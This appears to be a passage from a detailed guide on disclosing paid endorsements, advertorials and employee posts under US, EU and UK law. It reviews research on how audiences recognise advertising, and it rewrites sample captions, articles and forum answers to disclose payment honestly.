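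A rule based on payment would miss a creator who promotes their own candles, since nobody pays them to do it even though they profit from every sale. Section 5a(4) deals with this by limiting its exception to promotion of other people's businesses, so a creator who promotes their own shop has commercial intent even if nobody pays them. The remaining question is whether followers can see that intent from the circumstances. In the 2021 cases, the Federal Court of Justice thought they could when well-known influencers promoted their own businesses.

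The CMA gives much less weight to what followers already know. It expects a label on the post itself, and does not let a creator rely on a profile page, earlier posts or a link. The duty also covers brands that the creator co-owns or works for, and brands that belong to family or friends. The FTC's position lies between the German and British ones, since its staff do not expect a disclosure where ownership is obvious from the endorsement itself. A post reading "my new candles are in the shop" would probably be acceptable without a label in Germany and the United States. In Britain it would still need the label "ad", and the CMA lists "my products" among the phrases to avoid as a label.

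### Who has to prove what

The FTC must prove that a connection is material. The Directive leaves the burden of proof to national law, but under Article 12, courts and authorities must be able to require a trader to produce evidence for factual claims, and to treat the claims as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. That power helps against a creator who writes that a gummy cured their insomnia, but it does not establish that anyone paid for the post. Germany fills that gap with its presumption of payment. The CMA's guidance contains no such presumption, although a regulator can investigate and demand documents, and a rival shop cannot.

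European claimants also have an easier time because national courts or authorities must be able to order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. National law must also let competitors or other organisations with a legitimate interest bring such practices before a court or authority, which is how one clothing retailer came to challenge another's magazine feature. The American buyers described earlier failed partly because they could not connect particular posts to particular purchases, which a competitor seeking only an order to stop does not have to do.

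### A sponsorship label and an AI label

Audiences learn from a sponsorship label that someone paid for or otherwise rewarded the message, and from an AI label how it was produced. Adding "written with AI" to a caption therefore does not disclose an 800-dollar payment, nor does adding "ad" disclose who or what chose the words. Followers deciding how far to trust the praise need to know about the payment far more than about the drafting.

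In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act, a separate regulation from 2024, governs AI labels. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. Those who use such systems must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

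Most promotional copy would therefore need no visible AI label under Article 50. A caption about gummies hardly informs the public on a matter of public interest, and a creator who reads and edits the draft before posting may meet the exception anyway. THE ARTICLE comes closer to needing a label, because a health page about sleep and back pain might count as informing the public on such a matter. If an editor checks the piece and takes responsibility for it, Article 50 no longer requires disclosure of AI authorship, but the mattress firm's payment must still be disclosed.

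Under the AI Act as adopted, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark output in machine-readable form. The proposal did not postpone the duty to disclose that published text is AI-generated.

As enacted, France's 2023 law required promotional images in which AI had produced a face or figure to carry the label *Images virtuelles*, in addition to the label disclosing the commercial deal.

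### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). A regulation applies in every member state without national legislation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new law would keep the substance of the existing rules and add nearly twenty obligations, including an article on influencer marketing.

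Under that article, influencers would have to disclose commercial intent clearly, prominently and unambiguously in each communication, using the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The French labels would in effect become European ones. On online platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, influencers would also have to use the platform's tool for declaring commercial content. Brands would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that their influencers comply. This addresses a complaint by the European Parliamentary Research Service that the parties' responsibilities are not always clear.

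The proposal would also make any breach of the new obligations unfair in itself. A claimant would no longer have to argue that an Instagram caption is "editorial content in the media" or show that the missing label was likely to change anyone's decision. This would settle the uncertainty about point 11 for most paid posts, but not for the creator with a candle shop, because the proposal defines influencer marketing as promotion "in exchange for payment". Posts about one's own products would apparently remain under the general rule on commercial intent, so the parties could still dispute whether followers can see that intent for themselves.

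The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements with an EU dimension. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for choosing a regulation, since the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, published on the day of the proposal, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) credited the proposal with turning many valuable ideas into legal language but questioned its scope and coherence. They left for later the question of how well it would protect consumers in relation to AI agents.

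The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions as of mid-November 2026 and may change the text considerably. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Until then, creators in the EU must still follow the 2005 Directive as written into each country's law.

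## Why hiding payment misleads even when every sentence is true

American, European and British law all treat failing to disclose a payment as a separate fault from saying something false. The creator in THE CAPTION could go wrong in three ways, which is why the two faults need to be separated.

The creator might make a false claim about the product, such as that the gummies cure insomnia. They might make a false claim about their own experience, by writing "I've slept through every night this week" without having opened the jar. Or they might not disclose the 800 dollar fee. Any of these can happen without the others. The gummies may work well even though the creator never tried them, and a creator who tried them and slept better may still hide the fee. Adding the word "ad" would reveal the payment, but it would not correct a false claim about the product or the creator's experience.

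The request mixes the second fault with the third. If the brand approached the creator, then "I just found these" misstates how they found the product. To examine silence about payment on its own, we can suppose that the creator has taken the gummies for three weeks and posts: "Two of these before bed, three weeks in, and I'm falling asleep faster. They taste like blackberry." The post is true but doesn't mention the 800-dollar payment.

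### The argument

The case for calling that post deceptive has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers give praise less weight when they know that the speaker took money for it.
2. When a post looks like independent opinion, readers infer that nobody paid for it.
3. They therefore rely on the praise more than they would if they knew about the payment.
4. The sponsor or the creator chose that form for this effect.
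5. So leaving out the payment deceives readers, although no sentence is false.

A creator who is paid to say that a product improved their sleep doesn't have to disclose everything. They need not mention a new pillow, for example, unless it might explain the improvement. Leaving out the payment is different because readers then assume the recommendation is unpaid, and that false belief affects how far they trust everything else in the post.

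The first three premises are enough to show that the post misleads, and the fourth adds that the creator misleads deliberately. A creator who forgets the label misleads followers without meaning to, and US and European regulators can act against that too.

### Why readers discount paid praise

Friestad and Wright (1994) supplied the psychology behind the first premise in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. They defined persuasion knowledge as what people know about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and about how to respond. People gain it through experience. For example, a shopper learns that a sales assistant on commission praises every coat, and stops treating the praise as information about the coat. The shopper may still buy the coat if they want it, because persuasion knowledge helps people pursue their own goals. According to Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty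 years of persuasion knowledge research*, the model has become more important over the past 30 years.

People can use what they know about persuasion only once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. A detail that seemed innocent then starts to look like a tactic, and readers revise their opinion of whoever used it. This is known as a change of meaning. A follower might at first read "three weeks in" as a diary entry but, after learning that the creator was paid, see it as a sales point and wonder whether the creator would have mentioned a bad night.

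An example with invented numbers shows why the discount is reasonable. Suppose a creator would praise 30 out of 100 good sleep aids and 3 out of 100 useless ones without payment, but 90 of the good ones and 60 of the useless ones for a fee. If a reader starts out thinking a product is as likely to be useless as good, unpaid praise should raise their confidence that it is good to 91%, because 30 of the 33 products praised are good. Paid praise should raise it only to 60%, because 90 of the 150 products praised are good. A reader who mistakes paid praise for unpaid praise ends up 31 percentage points too confident.

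Readers who recognise a native advertisement generally think less of the content, the brand and the publisher, according to research reviewed in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018). In the paper's own experiment, readers who recognised a sponsored article rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 among those who did not. This difference does not establish that recognition lowered the ratings, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to recognise the advertisement. Those who did were younger and better educated, and may have been more sceptical to begin with.

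Not everyone discounts paid praise. The Advertising Standards Authority's *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025), a British survey, found that 36% of people trusted influencers to promote only brands they really believe in, while 41% did not. One teenage girl said that an ad from an influencer she knew would make her more interested in the product. The first premise is true of many readers, though not all, and that is enough for the argument.

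A creator who sincerely likes the gummies can reasonably object that the arithmetic assumes money lowers the creator's standards. If it doesn't, followers are wrong to discount the recommendation, and mentioning the fee would lead them to distrust an honest opinion. The music influencers who told NPR that they would probably have promoted the same songs anyway could make this objection.

A sincere creator isn't lying, but a fee also affects which products followers hear about. A creator may honestly like five brands of sleep gummy and post about the one that paid. Followers who think the post is unpaid will assume that this brand stood out from the rest, when it may only have been good enough and had a marketing budget. They also can't check how sincere the creator is. A creator who thinks it unfair for followers to trust a paid recommendation less can disclose the fee and add "I was buying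 these before they paid me", if that is true. Some followers will still distrust a recommendation that deserved their trust, which is a real drawback of disclosure. Hiding the fee avoids this by preventing followers from judging for themselves how much the payment matters.

### Whether readers already know

The second premise fails if readers already assume that someone paid. Publishers have long said that they do. Lewis Dvorkin, who led the expansion of *Forbes* magazine's sponsored-content programme, said of readers, "They get the drill" (Fortune, 2014). A survey of 542 people cast doubt on this, even for labelled articles. Only half thought "Sponsored Content" meant that a sponsor had paid for and influenced the article, and a fifth thought an editorial team had produced it with a sponsor's money.

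The objection is stronger for influencers. In the British survey, 69% of people said they expected to see influencer advertising on social media. But FTC staff point out that followers can know how the industry works without knowing whether a particular post is paid for. Several experiments have tested whether people can tell.

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans published two of the best-known experiments on whether readers recognize native advertising in 2016. In the first, people read a page with two stories, one of them a native advertisement that quoted an executive of a made-up company. The advertisement came in 12 versions, with different label wordings and positions. Only 17 of 242 readers, or 7%, identified it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the second experiment, which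 tracked readers' eyes, 17% recognized the advertisement. When the label was at the top of the page, only 40% of readers looked at it.

Amazeen and Wojdynski ran a larger test in early 2017 with a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read a 515-word article about mobile banking, labelled as sponsored content from Bank of America in various wordings, on a page that looked like Vox, *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. A smaller group read the same text as an ordinary news article with a display advertisement in the middle. The researchers then asked readers whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where it was and why they thought so. Readers counted as having recognised the sponsored article as advertising if their answer referred to the article or the page as a whole. Only 9% of those who saw a sponsored version did so, ranging from 3.4%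 when it was labelled "partner content" to 12% when it was labelled a paid advertisement.

These tests are demanding because readers had to remember the page and say without prompting that the article itself was an advertisement, so the tests may have missed some who briefly suspected it. The experiments are also about ten years old and used news articles, which readers may trust more than a creator's feed.

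The Advertising Standards Authority commissioned a more recent and much easier test. In July 2025, 1,900 people aged 13 to 64 watched mock Instagram and TikTok feeds and marked posts as "definitely an ad", "maybe an ad" or "not an ad". The feeds included eight real influencer advertisements, whose labels the researchers swapped or removed. When these advertisements had no label, 49% of responses were "definitely an ad" and 21% were "maybe an ad". In the remaining 30% or so, people took a paid post for an unpaid one. Brands' own advertisements were marked "definitely an ad" 74% of the time.

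People were far better at spotting advertising than the newspaper readers, but they had been told to look for it, unlike someone scrolling through a feed at home. The feeds also included product reviews that nobody had paid for, and 51% of responses to those were "definitely an ad" too. If people could tell paid praise from unpaid praise, they should have been much surer that the paid praise was advertising. The comparison rests on only eight influencer advertisements and four reviews, and one of the reviews, a round-up of products from several brands, was mistaken for an ad 62% of the time. Even so, it suggests that much of the apparent recognition is general suspicion.

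Followers who know a creator are somewhat better at recognizing the creator's ads, though not reliably. Among people familiar with the fitness influencer Matt Does Fitness, 52% were sure that his post for the clothing brand Gymshark was an advertisement, compared with 41% of everyone else. For the businesswoman Trinny Woodall, the figures were 46% and 40%. These posts were among those where familiarity helped most, and the percentages include responses to versions with labels.

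*Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a small test of chatbot answers. The language model GPT-4 inserted advertisements into answers from two AI search engines and was then tested on whether it could find them. Three people checked 50 of the advertisements that GPT-4 had missed, and as a group they overlooked only three. They also checked 50 cases where GPT-4 had wrongly reported an advertisement, and in 26 of them a majority agreed with it. Some of the original answers already read like advertising, so even careful readers could not reliably tell from promotional language whether anyone had paid.

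The experiments narrow the second premise but do not refute it. Many readers suspect they are looking at an advertisement, and a disguised post misleads them less. But a large minority, about 30% in the British test, mistakes an unlabelled paid post for an unpaid one even when looking for advertisements. That would probably satisfy the FTC's significant-minority standard, though it would not settle whether the post fails Europe's average-consumer test.

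General suspicion also doesn't fix the problem for readers who feel it. In the invented example above, a reader who thinks a fee is as likely as not should be 66% confident that the product is good after reading the praise. That is too high for a paid post, which deserves 60%, and far too low for an unpaid one, which deserves 91%. The suspicion behind "everyone knows" is therefore part of the damage, because the customer in THE FAN POST loses most of the credit that an honest opinion should earn when other people hide their fees.

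### Whether a good product makes the silence harmless

An eye-tracking study gives some direct support for the third premise, that readers rely more on praise when they don't notice it was paid for. Hübner, Thalmann and Henseler (2025) showed 152 participants mock Instagram feeds that mixed sponsored and ordinary posts in *Blending in or standing out?*. People spent less time looking at the sponsored posts overall. When they looked early at a disclosure or a button such as "shop now", their attention to the rest of the post often dropped at once. When they missed these cues, they engaged with the advertisement about as much as with a friend's post.

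*Now you see me, now you don’t* (2025), a news article from the journal's publisher, reports that in interviews after the experiment, many participants were shocked at how many advertisements they had missed. Some felt tricked, and others did not mind. The experiment measured where people looked, not what they believed or bought. It does show that people treat the same kind of content differently depending on whether they notice that it is an advertisement.

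A sponsor might accept all this and still ask what harm hiding the payment does if a follower who trusted the post too much gets gummies that work at a fair price.

Suppose a friend recommends a plumber without mentioning that they get a cut of the bill, and the plumber fixes the boiler. Most people would still feel misled when they found out, because they would have asked for a second quote if they had known. Similarly, if the follower had known about the fee, they might have compared brands, read an independent review or decided that they didn't need gummies at all. A good result does not show that they would have made the same choice.

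The objection also assumes that somebody knows the product is good. The brand has an obvious incentive to think so, and the creator has only one person's experience over three weeks. Gummies that suit the creator may do nothing for a follower, or may interact badly with that follower's medication. Readers discount paid praise partly because they can't check whether a product will suit them before they buy it.

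The quality of the product affects how serious the deception is. Hiding a fee for promoting decent gummies is less serious than hiding one for promoting a useless supplement that someone takes instead of seeing a doctor. But the argument is that the post deceives, which it can do even when buyers like the product.

### Whether all advertising hides something

Advertisers hide many things that nobody asks them to reveal. They do not mention the food stylist in a burger commercial or explain the golden light in a perfume advertisement. If hidden technique were deceptive, nearly all advertising would be. On this view, a relaxed tone and an unmentioned fee are just two more techniques, and the fourth premise wrongly implies that ordinary craft is sinister.

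But viewers of the burger commercial know that it is a commercial. They expect flattering light and can allow for it without knowing how the crew achieved it. When a sponsor hides that something is an advertisement, readers have no reason to make allowances. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, the sponsor keeps readers from being on their guard, whereas an ordinary advertiser only hides the details of a tactic from people who already are.

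There is also evidence that some sponsors want readers to miss the payment. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite Mara Einstein's book *Black Ops Advertising*, which reports that publishers made labels on sponsored material less prominent after advertisers complained that it was too recognisable. NPR describes the same motive more bluntly in its account of record companies asking creators not to disclose payment. Advertisers who wanted only an attractive format would have no reason to object to a noticeable label.

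A friendly, informal style can make an advertisement much harder to recognise. Intent is harder to establish from the style alone, because creators write that way about everything and a brand may ask for it because stiff copy is dull. In the British test, 82% of those who responded said "definitely an ad" to an unlabelled post for the chemist Boots, in which the creator held products up to the camera and listed their benefits. For an unlabelled set of holiday pictures featuring clothes from Gap, the figure was 29%. People told the researchers that they looked for a "salesy" tone, repeated brand names and unqualified praise. Anyone who asks for a caption that sounds "like I just found these" is asking the drafter to remove those signs.

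The creator could keep the caption's relaxed tone and disclose the payment where followers will see and understand it. Those followers would no longer infer that nobody had paid, so the second premise would be false in their case and the argument would not apply.

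## What makes a disclosure adequate

A creator who discloses a fee can still do it badly. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, only 9% of readers recognised the labelled article as advertising. American regulators require disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous", and in 2023 the FTC added a definition of that phrase to its Endorsement Guides.

### The standard

Under the definition, a disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand.

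The size, contrast, location and time on screen of a written disclosure determine whether people are likely to miss it. In one of the FTC's examples, an influencer relies on a platform's own label, which appears for five seconds in small white type on a pale photograph, next to other text the influencer added. The agency considers that label inadequate, as it does one that people can read on a computer but not on a phone.

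Whether a disclosure is easy to understand depends on its audience. A disclosure in English fails if the advertisement is in another language and aimed at people who don't understand English. FTC staff also warn that wording that works for adults may not work for teenagers, and that research suggests disclosures will not work for younger children.

The disclosure should also be in the same medium as the claim. A creator who praises the gummies aloud should disclose the fee aloud, and one who also holds up the jar should put the disclosure on screen, because people who watch with the sound off would otherwise miss it.

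An online disclosure should be unavoidable, so that nobody has to click to find it. A label behind a "more" link fails if people can see the praise without clicking. One commenter told the FTC that this requirement was unlikely to benefit consumers, and another opposed the whole definition and wanted more flexibility. Followers who take a post for unpaid opinion have no reason to look for a disclosure, though those who care about sponsorship could press "more".

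Nothing else in the message may contradict or weaken the disclosure. A caption that opens with "Ad" but later includes "nobody asked me to post this" would not meet the standard.

### Which words work

French law originally prescribed two labels, but the FTC leaves the wording to the people making the disclosure. Its staff have commented on many common wordings.

| Wording | View of FTC staff | Reason |
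|---|---|---|
| "Ad", "#ad" or "Paid ad" at the start | Likely to work | Plain, and "#ad" covers free products as well as payment |
| "Sponsored" at the start | Might work | "Sponsored by [brand]" is clearer |
| "#ambassador" or "#partner" | Ambiguous | Adding the brand's name helps |
| "Gifted" | Inadequate alone | "Gifted by [brand]" works if the product was the only reward |
| "Thank you, [brand]" | Inadequate | The creator may just like the product |
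| "#endorsement" | Inadequate | Most people don't know the FTC's meaning of the word |
| A personal discount code | Doubtful | It suggests a relationship, but perhaps not a financial one |

Most weak labels suggest a friendly relationship with the brand without revealing that the brand paid. A label can also mislead by being incomplete. If a reviewer was paid to try an unreleased game and mentions only a "sneak peek", readers learn about the early access but not the fee.

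According to Manatt's *An In-Depth Look at the FTC’s Updates to the Endorsement Guides*, the FTC considers the label "affiliate link" inadequate on its own and "commissionable link" unclear. It accepts "paid link" if readers can see the label and the review at the same time.

Some creators look for a label that technically discloses the deal without drawing attention to it. In Digiday's *In creator marketing, loose disclosures are finally catching up* (2025), Zach Williamson, who runs the account Culture Crave, says he tags the sponsor and adds a handshake emoji. Companies that want no disclosure at all agree to this when he suggests it, which is a reason to doubt that the emoji tells followers much. In its advice on native advertising, the FTC warns against unfamiliar icons, and a handshake could just as well mean thanks or friendship.

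### When to name the sponsor

The label "Ad" is often enough when a post praises a single brand. FTC staff advise naming the sponsor when its identity is unclear and would matter to consumers.

In 2023, the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body for advertising, reviewed social media posts by three publishers, including *Travel + Leisure* and *US Weekly*. The posts showed pictures of Cariuma sneakers with the word "Sponsored" under the publisher's name. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the NAD concluded that readers could not tell whether Cariuma or the publisher was the sponsor, and it recommended disclosing the brand's involvement.

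Naming the wrong company can be just as misleading. A network of YouTube channels that was arranging reviews for a game's marketer asked FTC staff whether the reviewers could say the network had sponsored them. The staff replied that viewers could mistake the network for a neutral third party and that the disclosure should name the game. By the same reasoning, a creator hired through an advertising agency should name the agency's client.

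### Where the label goes in a post or video

Instagram shows only the first two or three lines of a long caption, so the label belongs in those lines. FTC staff do not insist that the label be the first word, but they warn that people are more likely to miss "#ad" at the end of a long post or among other hashtags. A disclosure in the comments does not count. Each sponsored post needs its own label because followers may not have seen the others.

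A label in the caption may not be enough. If the photograph itself promotes the product and a significant minority of viewers never read the caption, the creator may need to put a label on the photograph. Someone who writes only the caption can't add that label.

A video's text description is a poor place for its only disclosure, since many people watch without reading it. The creator should disclose the payment in the video itself, at the start of a review or just before a sponsored segment in a longer video. People can join a live stream at any point, so FTC staff suggest repeating the disclosure or keeping it on screen throughout.

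### Whether a platform's own label is enough

FTC staff welcome platforms' disclosure tools but do not promise that using one will satisfy the law. The influencer and the brand remain responsible for making sure the disclosure is adequate.

Two NAD decisions from late 2025 reached different conclusions about the same tool. Creators who promote products through TikTok Shop earn a commission on sales, and TikTok automatically labels their videos "creator earns commission". In October the NAD decided a case about supplements sold by Reus Research. Sunderji (2025) explains in *Creator Earns Commission on TikTok* that the NAD found the label's wording clear and its colours generally conspicuous, but thought the label was so small that viewers could easily miss it. The NAD recommended both spoken and written disclosures.

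In November the NAD accepted the label in Procter & Gamble's case against Blueland, which sells cleaning products. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Blueland TikTok Shop Influencer Disclosures Appropriate* (2025), the decision covered creators whose only ties to Blueland were free products and the commission. Kelley Drye's *NAD Addresses Disclosures on TikTok Shop* cites a footnote suggesting that the NAD might have decided differently if the free products had been worth more. Blueland also found four creators who may have had other paid arrangements with it and asked them to add a disclosure or take their posts down.

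The Blueland decision makes sense as a judgement about wording, because "Creator earns commission" accurately describes the main tie and a free bottle of cleaner adds little to it. The decision is harder to reconcile with the earlier one on the label's size. If viewers of supplement videos could easily miss the label, it isn't obvious why viewers of cleaning videos would notice it. Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025) advises brands that platform tools alone are usually not enough.

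The NAD has not settled whether the TikTok Shop label covers bonuses on top of commission. Procter & Gamble raised that question about rewards offered by the soap company Dr. Squatch, according to Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions about Content Creator Disclosures*. Dr. Squatch stopped using the posts, so the NAD did not rule on them. The 800 dollars in THE CAPTION is a simpler case, because the label would wrongly describe a flat fee as a commission.

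### The caption rewritten

Suppose the brand is called Nodwell and the creator really has taken the gummies for three weeks. This version has several disclosures, none of them adequate:

> Okay, I just found these and I'm obsessed. Two before bed and I'm falling asleep so much faster. Blackberry is the one to get. Thank you @nodwell for the goodies! #sleep #nightroutine #gifted #partner

This version is adequate:

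> Ad: Nodwell paid me to post about these gummies. I've taken two before bed for three weeks, and I'm falling asleep faster. Blackberry is the one to get.

The disclosure is now at the start, where followers will see it without pressing "more". "Paid me" replaces the thanks and the two hashtags, none of which revealed the fee. "#gifted" was misleading because it suggests that the creator received only the gummies. The new caption also drops "I just found these", which would contradict the disclosure if Nodwell approached the creator.

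The praise is almost unchanged. The creator can keep the remark about falling asleep faster if it is true and Nodwell has evidence that the gummies have that effect.

### Labels on articles

Readers judge who is behind an article partly from its layout, so a label may have to counteract the impression given by the rest of the page. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016, issued December 2015), the agency considers the "net impression" an advertisement leaves on reasonable consumers, taking into account its overall appearance and its similarity to the unpaid content around it. A label helps only if it is prominent and plain enough to correct a misleading impression.

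In the 1960s, the FTC considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants but read like a feature, with details about the chefs and how they prepared the meals. The agency wanted the word "ADVERTISEMENT" printed in clear type close to the column. It also warned that an advertisement could copy a news article so exactly that this caption would be meaningless and could not cure the deception.

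The FTC has brought cases over websites that promoted weight-loss pills and other products through fake news reports. The sites used reporters' bylines, the trademarks of real news companies and sections for reader comments. Some had the word "Advertorial" in small print in the top border, but the FTC still alleged that the format was deceptive.

A label can also come too late. If readers click on a headline because they think it leads to a news story, a label on the next page doesn't undo the deception that got them there. The FTC compares this with an old case in which encyclopedia salespeople got into people's homes by posing as surveyors. Readers should therefore be able to tell that an article is paid for before they click. The article page needs a label too, because some readers will arrive from a shared link.

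FTC staff recommend placing the label immediately above or in front of the headline, where readers usually look first. They suggest "Ad", "Advertisement" or "Paid Advertisement" and advise against "Promoted". They also warn that readers may take "Presented by" or "Sponsored by", followed by a company's name, to mean that the company funded an article without influencing it. This fits poorly with their advice on social media, where they prefer "Sponsored by [brand]" to "Sponsored" alone, probably because readers know companies sometimes fund journalism they don't control, whereas a creator's sponsored post is more obviously a paid recommendation. "Advertisement" avoids this ambiguity in both articles and social media posts.

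The FTC announced its case over Lord & Taylor's dress campaign, described in the first section, three months after the policy statement. It separately charged Lord & Taylor with presenting the influencers' posts as the independent statements of impartial people, failing to disclose that it had paid the influencers, and passing off the *Nylon* article and an Instagram post by the magazine as *Nylon*'s own opinion.

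The tag and hashtag that Lord & Taylor required showed followers which brand the dress came from, but not that the company had paid for the post. Lord & Taylor could easily have added labels when it reviewed the article and posts before publication. The FTC's settlement required the company to make sure its influencers disclose their ties and to monitor its endorsement campaigns, and barred it from presenting paid advertising as independent.

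### The article rewritten

Suppose the firm in THE ARTICLE is called Larkfield Mattresses and has bought space in a real local newspaper. The following label is inadequate:

> **Why your back hurts in the morning**
>
> By the Health Desk
>
> *[The article follows, with this line at the end:]* Presented by Larkfield Mattresses

This one should work:

> **ADVERTISEMENT: paid for by Larkfield Mattresses**
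>
> **Why your back hurts in the morning, and how to choose a mattress**
>
> By Larkfield Mattresses

Readers now see the label before the headline instead of at the end of the article. "Advertisement: paid for by" removes the suggestion that Larkfield merely funded the newspaper's work. The byline had to change because "the Health Desk" credits the newspaper's staff with a piece they didn't write, which would contradict even a prominent label. The longer headline makes the commercial subject clear, but it could not replace the label. The newspaper should also put "Advertisement" before the headline wherever it lists the article and in the link that readers share.

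If Larkfield instead publishes the article on its own website, designed to look like a newspaper, these changes may not be enough. The safer course is to drop the newspaper design and publish the article under its own name and logo.

### What labels do to audiences

A label that meets the legal standard may still have little effect on what people choose. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend et al., 2020) combined many experiments and found that, on average, disclosure made people more likely to recognise and resist advertising and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. These effects give sponsors some reason to prefer an inconspicuous label.

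Some creators have told their managers or agencies that platforms show labelled posts to fewer people, according to Digiday. Two talent managers said their clients charge more for sponsored posts on platforms where the clients are trying to grow. These reports from people in the business do not establish that the label causes the drop, since followers may be less interested in advertisements.

A recent experiment with chatbots found a weaker effect on choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed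 to promote those books.

Another group used the same kind of chatbot but was warned that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. In that group 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points less than without the warning and label. The difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% range from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1 point, so the warning and label may have had a moderate effect, but a large one is unlikely.

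The label and warning helped people notice the promotion. The researchers scored participants on how accurately they identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still low for people who had been warned and had seen labels during the task.

The experiment is better evidence about labels inside chatbots than about labels on text that a chatbot drafts, such as a published caption. The chatbot could respond to each reader's tastes and keep making its case, while a caption is the same for everyone. Participants also had to pick a book, so the experiment measured which one they chose. Followers who see "Ad" above a post about gummies can scroll past or decide not to buy any. The label might have more effect there, though followers who already trust the creator could also ignore it.

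### Whether disclosure can backfire

Disclosure might make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by having participants estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when participants guessed high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who could keep it secret. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

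Disclosure may lead advisers to exaggerate, either to compensate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel that disclosing gives them moral licence to do so. Similarly, a creator who has written "Ad" at the top of a post might feel free to call the gummies they are promoting life-changing, assuming that everyone knows how advertising works.

This is a good reason to check the rest of the caption after adding a label, and it is why the rewritten caption limits its praise to the creator's own experience. The FTC's Guides require an honest opinion with or without a label, but that won't stop all exaggeration. The experiment shows that people can make worse estimates with a disclosure than without one.

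The case for disclosure therefore rests partly on letting people decide for themselves how much a payment matters, as in the example of the friend who recommends a plumber for a cut of the bill, and not only on helping them make better choices. The FTC takes a similar view of which facts are material. It accepts consumers' preferences without asking whether they are objectively justified. It also points out that knowing the source can affect whether people engage with an advertisement, before they consider buying anything.

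The chatbot experiment offers some evidence that people want this information. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their chosen book or exchange it for a dollar, then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, which suggests the labels had not made the promotion fully clear.

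## Invented customers and planted answers that a label cannot repair

A disclosure adds a fact about a real speaker. When the creator in THE CAPTION writes "Ad" above an honest opinion, followers get the opinion and a reason to discount it. If nobody holds the opinion, followers should give the praise no weight at all, but the label only leads them to give it less.

In the earlier sleep-aid example, which used invented numbers, paid praise raised a reader's confidence in a product from 50% to 60%. Praise from a made-up customer should leave it at 50%, because a firm that makes up its customers will praise a good product and a useless one alike. A reader who mistakes the made-up customer for a real, unpaid one ends up at 91%. Adding "Ad" would bring that down only to 60%, because the reader would take it to mean that a sponsor paid a real person for a real opinion. Astroturfing makes the error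 worse, because two made-up customers who seem to agree independently would take the reader to 99%.

### The forum answer rewritten

Suppose the employee in THE FORUM ANSWER works for Hallam, which makes air purifiers, and someone on the forum wants one that is quiet enough for a bedroom. The requested reply might read:

> I've had the Hallam 2 next to my bed since March and I forget it's on. My partner's hay fever is so much better too. It's worth every penny.

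Putting "I work for Hallam" at the front doesn't fix this. Readers would now believe that a Hallam employee has slept beside the machine since March and has a partner with hay fever. "I work for Hallam, but I'm speaking as a customer" is no better, because the customer exists only in the request. The employee has to start again in their own voice:

> I work in marketing at Hallam, so I'm not neutral. The Hallam 2 runs at 22 decibels on its lowest setting. It's built for rooms up to 20 square metres, so if yours is bigger I'd look at something else.

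The employee must supply the figures, and they must be true. The hay fever claim is gone because Hallam would need evidence for a health claim no matter who made it. An employee who really keeps one by the bed can say so too. "I work at Hallam and have one at home" describes a real experience, so disclosing the job is enough.

### The American rule on fake reviews and testimonials

Since 21 October 2024, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), Part 465 of Title 16, has prohibited invented customers in the United States. Unlike the Endorsement Guides, it has the force of law. The FTC wanted the rule partly because the Supreme Court, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, had removed one of the agency's ways to get refunds for consumers. The rule lets the agency seek refunds in a single proceeding, and also civil penalties. The FTC cited reports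 that generative AI had made fake reviews easier to write as part of its evidence that they were widespread.

Section 465.2 forbids a business to write, create or sell a review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It also forbids a business to buy such a review, or spread such a testimonial, when the business knew or should have known of the misrepresentation. This second ban exempts general invitations to buyers to post about their experience, so Hallam can ask its real customers for reviews.

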